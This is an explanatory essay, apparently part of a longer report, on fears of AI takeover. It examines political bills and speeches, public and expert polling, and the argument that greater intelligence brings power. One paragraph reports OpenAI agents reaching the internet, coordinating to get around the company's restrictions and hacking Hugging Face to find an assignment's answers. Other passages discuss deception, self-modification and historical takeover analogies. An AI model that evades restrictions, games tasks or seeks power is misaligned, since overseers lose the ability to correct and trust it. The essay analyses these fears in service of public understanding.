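Comparisons with nuclear weapons were common in all three newspapers in the Manchester study, and politicians also compare AI to nuclear disasters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, at the launch of a bill to ban superintelligence, said AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. The bomb comparison warns about a technology that kills people when somebody decides to use it, while the Chernobyl comparison warns about one whose operators lose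 control of it. Both support the argument that AI could do enormous damage and that governments should inspect it and negotiate treaties about it. They give no reason to think that AI would end up in charge, because bombs and reactors have no intelligence or goals.

Describing AI as a new species suggests that it could come to dominate humanity. Samuel Butler used the image for machines in 1863, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed in a 2024 talk that people think of AI as a new digital species. The image also appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

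Like Vinge's remark about rabbits, the image makes it easy to skip the rest of the argument, including why AI systems would compete with people at all. Animals compete because evolution favoured those that survived and bred, but companies train AI systems for other purposes, so the comparison alone doesn't show that these systems would compete with us. Nor does the image depend wholly on superior intelligence, because a species can also win by outnumbering its rivals, much as Čapek's robots did.

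Some researchers would replace the popular images of AI with duller ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that they compare language models to libraries, which make information available, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise it. These comparisons would discourage people from asking whether the machine is cleverer than they are. They would not necessarily reassure people, who can fear a bureaucracy's power without thinking it has a mind.

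### What the letters, bills and speeches say the danger is

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Its concerns include nonhuman minds, propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". Propaganda and economic replacement are possible ways of losing control, but the letter does not connect either of them to that outcome. It also says that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" AI systems, which would be a problem even if they were less intelligent than people.

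The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists feared results, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, but does not explain how any of them would come about.

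The vagueness of the call to ban AI superintelligence probably helped it win support. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. More than 71,000 signatures followed. People who disagree about whether the danger is unemployment, tyranny or extinction can still agree on a limit to how capable machines should become. But that limit does nothing about less capable systems that people have put in charge of too much.

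In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text sets a slightly higher threshold for the first kind, which must beat people in most domains or tasks. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is closer to what most researchers call artificial general intelligence.

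The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Help with weapons is dangerous mainly because of the people who would ask for it. Deception and self-modification are more relevant to loss of control, since they could let a system avoid correction. A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan says means systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Officials can measure computing much more easily than intelligence, but the amount used to train a system doesn't directly measure what it can do.

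Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the precursor traits. This seems right as an objection to the wording, because a ban on anything that can deceive people would cover a great many chatbots unless the law said how well or how often. It is a weaker objection to the worry itself, since someone who thinks deception is a route to losing control is unlikely to be reassured that AI already deceives people. The wording of the first definition has a similar problem, since the strongest systems arguably match people across a broad range of tasks already.

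The sponsors' evidence fits the precursor traits better than it fits the ban on superior intelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet by themselves and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. It quotes messages between the agents, such as "We should obey collective", that make them sound like conspirators. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says they were hacking another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to an assignment. Either way, they got out of control without being superintelligent. Yet Sanders described the danger in terms of intelligence when he spoke to the Associated Press, asking whether people want something that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently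 of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Other lawmakers focus their warnings on the actions AI systems can take. Representative Ted Lieu argued for his Kill Switch Act by saying that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as "executing financial transactions or controlling transportation systems". He warns in his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that powerful systems can "resist human intervention". A British lawmaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons wanted a ban on superintelligence. He imagined a rogue power in the country's data centres, "capable of seizing control of our critical infrastructure" and running influence operations.

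President Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would say it in place of "AI" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", and added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A week later he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though it left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Used this way, the word no longer marks a threshold and covers even an agency's spam filter. Trump's fear is that China might win the race, which is a fear about which people will have power. The new name makes the debate harder to follow, because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence while the government now uses the term for products that millions of people have on their phones.

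The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, focused on human control in a speech on 30 November 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but Burnham's stated principle does not depend on how intelligent the machines become. It would apply equally to firms and ministries handing over the economy to ordinary AI systems one contract at a time. He wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The hard part will be deciding what counts as control, since a minister who approves whatever an AI system recommends is still formally in charge.

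A simple test separates these texts: would the danger remain if AI never became more intelligent than people?

| Text | Intelligence threshold | Mechanism or ability named | Danger without superior intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, replacement of workers | Yes, in part |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Outperforms all humans on nearly all cognitive tasks | None | Not addressed |
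| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across many tasks | Overthrow of government, deception, self-modification, help with weapons | Yes |
| Lieu's Kill Switch Act | None in his argument | Resistance to intervention, control of transport and finance | Yes |
| Trump's order and speech, 2026 | None, since the name covers all AI | A rival country wins the race | Yes, but from people |
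| Burnham's speech, 2026 | None, though he warns of a tipping point | AI that improves itself without human direction | Yes |

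## What do the public and AI researchers fear?

Politicians disagree about whether the danger comes from how intelligent AI becomes or from what people let it do. Most Americans want humans to stay in control of AI, but when pollsters make them choose, more fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. AI researchers are more hopeful than the public, although about half of those who answered a large 2023 survey put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 5% or more.

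### General worry about AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mix, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Respondents were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally (31% negative, 23% positive). Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about society, with 48% expecting a negative effect, although they use AI more than older adults do.

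In the same Pew survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same result from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research group NORC on 24–28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% said "too quickly" and 8% said "too slowly". The similar figures don't show that opinion held steady over a summer of stories about AI agents escaping their restrictions, because the polls handled uncertainty differently. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while almost everyone in the later poll gave an opinion. YouGov (2026) got 71% and then 65% on two similar questions within a month, so differences of a few points mean little.

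Poll results on AI depend heavily on whether people are offered a middle option. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 9% said it does more good than harm and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, didn't offer that middle option. In that poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good than harm. Most people seem to have mixed feelings and choose a side only when they must.

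None of these questions is about machines taking over. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about work or privacy. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

### Will AI end the human race?

Questions about extinction are closer to the subject, but the answers vary widely. YouGov (2023) asked one version just after the first big open letter on AI risk, and in 2026 it asked a broader one about technology in general. Android Central reported on a third version, apparently from late October 2025. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers an online survey that the firm Public First ran for *Politico*. Quinnipiac University Poll asked its own version in a follow-up poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

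| Source | Date and sample | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 US adults | "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Android Central | Late 2025; Americans | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026; 2,177 US adult citizens | "A technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
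| Anadolu Agency | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. Many things could threaten human survival without ending it. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because a person who gives extinction a 1% chance may still be very concerned about it, given the stakes. "Likely" is closer to a probability, but it would still be unwise to take the answers literally. In the *Politico* poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", but if one adult in six really believed that, their retirement saving would probably reflect it.

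Some of the rise may be real, since the two highest figures come from September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. The figures had not risen steadily before then. YouGov's figure for AI had fallen to 37% by March 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

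The increase since 2023 also appears among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty is a plausible reason for the split, since both groups had seen the same technology improve and President Trump has dismissed talk of existential danger. But it is not a complete explanation, because 60% of Trump's voters in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk.

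The polls also hint at how much the fear depends on intelligence. In the poll that Android Central reported, 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". That wording builds in the comparison argument, because respondents could not agree that AI would become very intelligent without also agreeing that people would lose control of it. YouGov asked about intelligence and danger separately in early 2026. In that survey, 19% said a technology was already more intelligent than people and another 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually, a total of 65%. Only 41% were concerned about technology ending humanity. So at least about a quarter of Americans think machines are or will be more intelligent than people but do not report being worried that technology will end humanity.

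People can also worry about AI without thinking it outperforms them. Gallup reports that Americans still think AI does worse than people on every task covered in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys, including driving and giving medical advice.

### Superhuman AI and machines in charge

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, commissioned a poll about superhuman AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, briefly describing the key terms before asking for their views. The institute reports that 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

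It is hard to object to waiting until something is safe, and many respondents may never have thought about superhuman AI before reading the description. Pollsters with no stake in the result also find that most people want to slow down, but support for a full stop depends on which alternatives the poll offers. Public First offered two main choices, and 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices in September, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

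Even more people support human control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. But the question does not define human control or specify what people would give up for it, so someone who wants an off switch and someone who wants a person to approve every AI decision can both agree.

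Researchers at Rutgers University asked about particular decisions instead. They surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026, using quotas rather than random sampling to match the population. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would keep AI out altogether.

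This reluctance does not seem to depend on thinking that the machine is bad at the job. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. Some of the 81% may have wanted both because two readers would catch more mistakes than one, not because they wanted a human in charge. But the 14% chose the human even though they had been told to assume the AI was more accurate. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

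These preferences may not stop people from handing over control gradually. In the Rutgers survey, 34% of people would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision, but a busy manager could accept every recommendation and still meet that condition. Worry does not keep people from using AI either, since 48% of daily users say they are worried about it.

### Where takeover ranks among other fears

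When people are asked about a list of harms, far fewer worry about human extinction than about everyday harms. In the early 2026 survey of technology in general, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, roughly twice the 41% who were concerned about human extinction. Job losses are another common concern, and Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

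AI also ranks low among the ways people think humanity could end. In an older YouGov poll about nine possible causes of extinction, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67% thought so of a world war and 62% of an act of God. The figure for AI was 44%, ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. These results are compatible because people can worry about both and still worry more about one.

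The Future of Life Institute's poll is an exception to the ranking. When its respondents rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, the most widely supported were extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. They had just read an explanation of superhuman AI, whereas someone asked about "technology" or "AI" probably thinks of a phone. Takeover may therefore rank low partly because most questions are about the AI people already have.

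### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In early 2025 Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The question was about daily life, so South Koreans may still fear that AI will take over.

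Britons have become more worried, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings. Researchers writing for NatCen (2025), which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views tend to be more positive about the benefits of a range of AI applications. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, reports that most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, although people generally expect it to increase unemployment.

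### Losing control and losing status

Polls record how many people fear AI, but they don't show well what those people fear about it. Psychologists have tried to separate the fear that machines will escape human control from the fear that they will make humans less special.

For *“Scary Robots”* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented eight familiar stories about AI to a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the UK. Four were hopes and four were fears, such as machines making people obsolete or rising against them. Only two of the hopes, a longer life and an easier one, produced more excitement than concern. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

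Respondents also felt unable to influence how AI develops. They blamed the power of companies and governments, or thought that technology develops on its own. Their fear is mostly about control by other people, and it matches the complaint that news coverage treats AI as something that will arrive whatever the public wants.

Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) tested the effect of disobedience in *Can we control it?* Participants watched videos of robots that either could or could not disregard human commands. Those who saw the robots that could disregard commands rated robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more opposed to robotics research. A robot that ignores orders is an obvious danger to safety, but it is less obvious why it would threaten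 people's sense of being human. Perhaps people think that giving the orders is part of what makes them special.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, *The interactive effects of robot anthropomorphism and robot ability* (2016), participants who heard that robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks felt more threatened by a robot that looked almost exactly like a person than by one that was plainly a machine. When participants heard nothing about ability, the robot's appearance made no significant difference. Fear of losing control does not easily explain this result, since an AI could run a power grid without looking human.

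The clearest evidence about status comes from Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023). They first identified which traits people think humans share with AI and which they consider distinctively human, such as having a personality or a sense of morality. In experiments that did not ask anyone to imagine a takeover, people who had read about advances in AI then rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human than people who had not.

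Many ordinary survey answers may also be partly about status. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 64% agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Someone could believe this even of an AI that did exactly as it was told. On a question that was directly about control, only 22% agreed that generative AI systems can make the right decisions without human supervision.

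Turing would have recognised the wounded pride in these responses, but the fear of machine rule may still be justified, because people can believe something true for vain reasons. Pride could also make people too relaxed. If they respond to each new machine ability by deciding that warmth or morality is what really matters, they may overlook that a machine could run an economy or a police force without either. These experiments recorded what people said just after watching a video or reading an article, so they are weak evidence about lasting beliefs.

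### What AI researchers expect

In YouGov's survey in early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, about the same share as among the public. AI specialists, a narrower group, seem more optimistic than the public. In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it identified from lists of authors and presenters at AI conferences. In results published in April 2025, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

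Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still seriously fear disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

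The survey also shows that experts, like other people, are sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it easier to imagine. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so it is impossible to tell how many researchers were thinking of AI killing people and how many were thinking of AI ruling them.

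Researchers ranked their worries much as the public does. They rated the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, as deserving substantial or extreme concern more often than any other scenario. Only about 15% of the researchers the survey team contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to compare AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term predictions, because knowing how AI works does not make someone a good forecaster. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. In 2025 the institute started a panel of more than 300 experts, whom it surveys repeatedly. The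 median member expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car, which changed society enormously without taking control of people.

All of these forecasts predate the burst of AI results in mathematics and computer science in the second half of 2026, and some of the experts would probably answer differently now.

### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against worrying about an AI catastrophe, and about their familiarity with the ideas behind those arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.) The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups differed in how important they thought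 AI safety was, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

If Field is right, experts disagree mainly about whether AI will have goals of its own and whether people can correct it, and less about how intelligent it will become. A researcher in the first group could expect AI to surpass humans at everything and still not be worried.

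Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with the standard concepts. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument that AI would seek power. Field concludes that explaining such ideas better would help. It might, but people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so worry could lead to familiarity with the concepts.

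With only 111 respondents, the clusters are a rough guide to what the whole field believes, and clustering can also divide what is really a gradual range of opinion. Each label also combines two separate questions, whether AI is a tool or an agent and whether people can control it. An agent can be controllable, as a well-supervised employee is, and a tool can be uncontrollable, like Forster's Machine, which had no ambitions but which nobody could repair.

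## Does greater intelligence bring power over the less intelligent?

The experts in Field's survey were divided mainly over goals and control, but several of the best-known warnings about AI start from the machines' intelligence. The argument is that humans decide what happens to other animals because we are cleverer, so machines cleverer than us would decide what happens to us. This comparison has some force, but the evidence from animals, human history and chess suggests that intelligence brings power only in combination with other things, such as shared knowledge, large numbers and a tolerable starting position.

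### From gorillas to machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, calls this "the gorilla problem". The economist Edoardo Campanella recounts in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and that the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Yet people now decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Russell told the NZ Herald that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and that he does not want humans to be in a similar position with superintelligent machines.

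Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives a version that takes only one sentence. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. The same holds generally, so a much more intelligent party gains power over a less intelligent one.
3. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than people.
4. Those systems will therefore gain power over people, unless people find a way to prevent it.

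Russell's own conclusion is milder than step 4. He says people will face "the problem of retaining power, forever", and thinks engineers could solve it by building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which people seldom state. Geoffrey Hinton comes close in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), where he says that on the whole "more intelligent things are not controlled by less intelligent things". The only good exception he knows of is a baby controlling its mother, but he adds that the difference in intelligence there is small and that it took a lot of evolution to make this happen. He also says that anyone who thinks AI will inevitably take over is crazy, and so is anyone who thinks it will all be fine.

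There are more exceptions than Hinton allows. Ministers give orders to physicists, and plenty of people work for a less clever boss. Hinton could fairly answer that these differences are small too. But almost every case with a large difference involves two species, and those cases have their own problems. His example of the mother and baby also works only because the mother cares about the baby, so what the more intelligent party wants seems to matter as well. Hinton apparently now agrees. In late 2025 he told Hejuan Zhao (2025) that the safest path is to design superintelligent systems to care about people as a mother cares about her infant.

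Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the single word "intelligence" with six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A machine that greatly excelled at the first could use it to acquire the other five. The list is more informative than the gorilla comparison because each item has a fairly clear connection to power. But anyone who uses the list no longer relies only on the comparison. They also have to show how much power a machine could gain through hacking or manipulation, which the gorilla comparison can't establish.

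Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They argue that we can know a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as an amateur can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. This is a good reply to someone who refuses to worry without a detailed story. However, people can predict that the chess program will win because they have seen such programs win thousands of games, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete for control of a country.

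The argument can also become circular, as it does when money counts as intelligence. Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". The definitions differ only in that last clause, so step 2 needs evidence that being good at achieving goals includes being good at achieving them when others are trying to stop you. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means getting what you want in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

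### What humans have that apes lack

Step 1, the claim that intelligence brings power over other species, is less obvious than it looks. It rests largely on the example of humans, and intelligence does not explain the general pattern among animals very well. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that elephants don't rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling their surroundings. It is also unclear which animals are more intelligent. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that such an order exists.

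To find out what is different about humans, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. Other tests were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching. On these the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children tended to copy the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

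At that age, children are no better than chimpanzees at working out how objects behave, but much better at learning from others. Critics objected that the experimenters were human, which gave the children an advantage in social tasks. That could explain some of the gap on those tasks, but not why the children did no better on the physical ones, as one would expect if human success came from raw problem-solving.

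The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds on this result in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people dominate the planet because each generation inherits tools and techniques that no individual could have invented. His evidence includes European explorers who were intelligent but lacked the cultural knowledge to survive in unfamiliar places. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned that local people ate a fern called nardoo, but they did not prepare it the local way, which removes a harmful substance. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it, and both died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

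Grace makes a similar point by imagining a genius born in the Stone Age, who might contribute a piece of rope, and even that took humanity millions of lifetimes. David Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including other agents, language and technology, rather than to the agent alone. Their reason is that an agent that performs well in one setting will generally do worse if the setting changes. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether Burke was more intelligent than a gorilla without saying where he was and who was with him.

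Henrich's account weakens step 1 but doesn't fully refute it. Gorillas raised by people still can't build up a human culture, so something about human minds made culture possible. A better version of step 1 would be that humans have power over other species because they can learn from one another and pool what they learn. Human brains were about their present size long before anyone farmed, and most of humanity's power came later. So the same amount of intelligence is compatible with living as scarce hunters on the savannah and with having nuclear weapons.

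Defenders of the comparison argument can reasonably reply that AI systems inherit human culture too. Engineers train language models on an enormous share of what people have written, and Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. A child needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of human knowledge, which is lost when that person dies. Once one AI system has learned something, engineers can copy the result to any number of machines. If humans owe their success to social learning, machines may have a greater capacity for it than we do.

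Grace guesses that this is right, and that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock and at coordinating with one another. But she notes that some of the inheritance isn't on the internet. People also learn by living among others and copying their habits, and a factory contains know-how that even its owner could not write down. People get power from their society through jobs, votes, bank accounts and others who listen to them. An AI system has these only if people grant them. Burke could not use the knowledge around him because he lacked the right relationship with the people who had it, and a machine that everyone distrusted could be in the same position.

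### Do clever people run things?

Many studies of humans have found a modest link between intelligence and leadership. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections, which means differences in intelligence account for about 7% of the differences in leadership. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) found that colleagues rated managers' leadership higher as IQ rose to about 120, and lower beyond that. One explanation is that very clever leaders struggle to make themselves understood. A machine that could adjust how it talks to each listener would presumably have less trouble with this.

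Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't enable them to dominate the world. Patel says that physicists do not run the world. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and that President Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

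These findings don't show that intelligence is unimportant. A reader on Patel's site asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Nearly everyone who competes for high office is already well above that level, so other traits determine who wins, much as height matters less among professional basketball players than in the general population.

A more serious objection is that differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Bostrom warns against thinking of a superintelligence as a scientific genius among average people, and suggests comparing it to an average person among beetles. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. She reports that the gap between the best and worst chess players is about 2,000 Elo points, while rough guesses for the gap between amateur and random play run from 400 to 2,800. If the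 same is true of other abilities, human differences are large enough that we can learn something about a superintelligence's power from how they affect power among people.

Studies of people hold culture and legal rights roughly constant, but they cover only the differences in intelligence found among humans. Differences between species are much larger, but the more intelligent species also has language and rifles. Neither kind of evidence shows what would happen if something far more intelligent than people started out with less than they have.

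### The conquest of the Americas

Some writers on AI cite historical cases in which a small group overcame a far larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and within about two years the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate surprise with an Aztec warrior who, watching the first ships arrive, could not have guessed that the strangers carried sticks that kill from a distance.

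There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs and Incas they conquered. They had steel, guns and horses, and they brought smallpox, to which the local people had no immunity. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing many of his men, but he took the city the following year with the help of tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other places hostile to the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed the new emperor and many of the city's defenders. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war.

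So the conquest is poor evidence for step 2. It instead supports the claim that an outnumbered group can win if it has better technology and can exploit its opponents' quarrels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on AI forecasts, argued this in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The Afonso of the title, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might not need an enormous lead either.

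But these men are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of them survived. All the conquerors also started with weapons and the backing of a kingdom. An AI system seeking power would first have to acquire weapons and allies, possibly from the people it was trying to overpower.

### Chess with missing pieces

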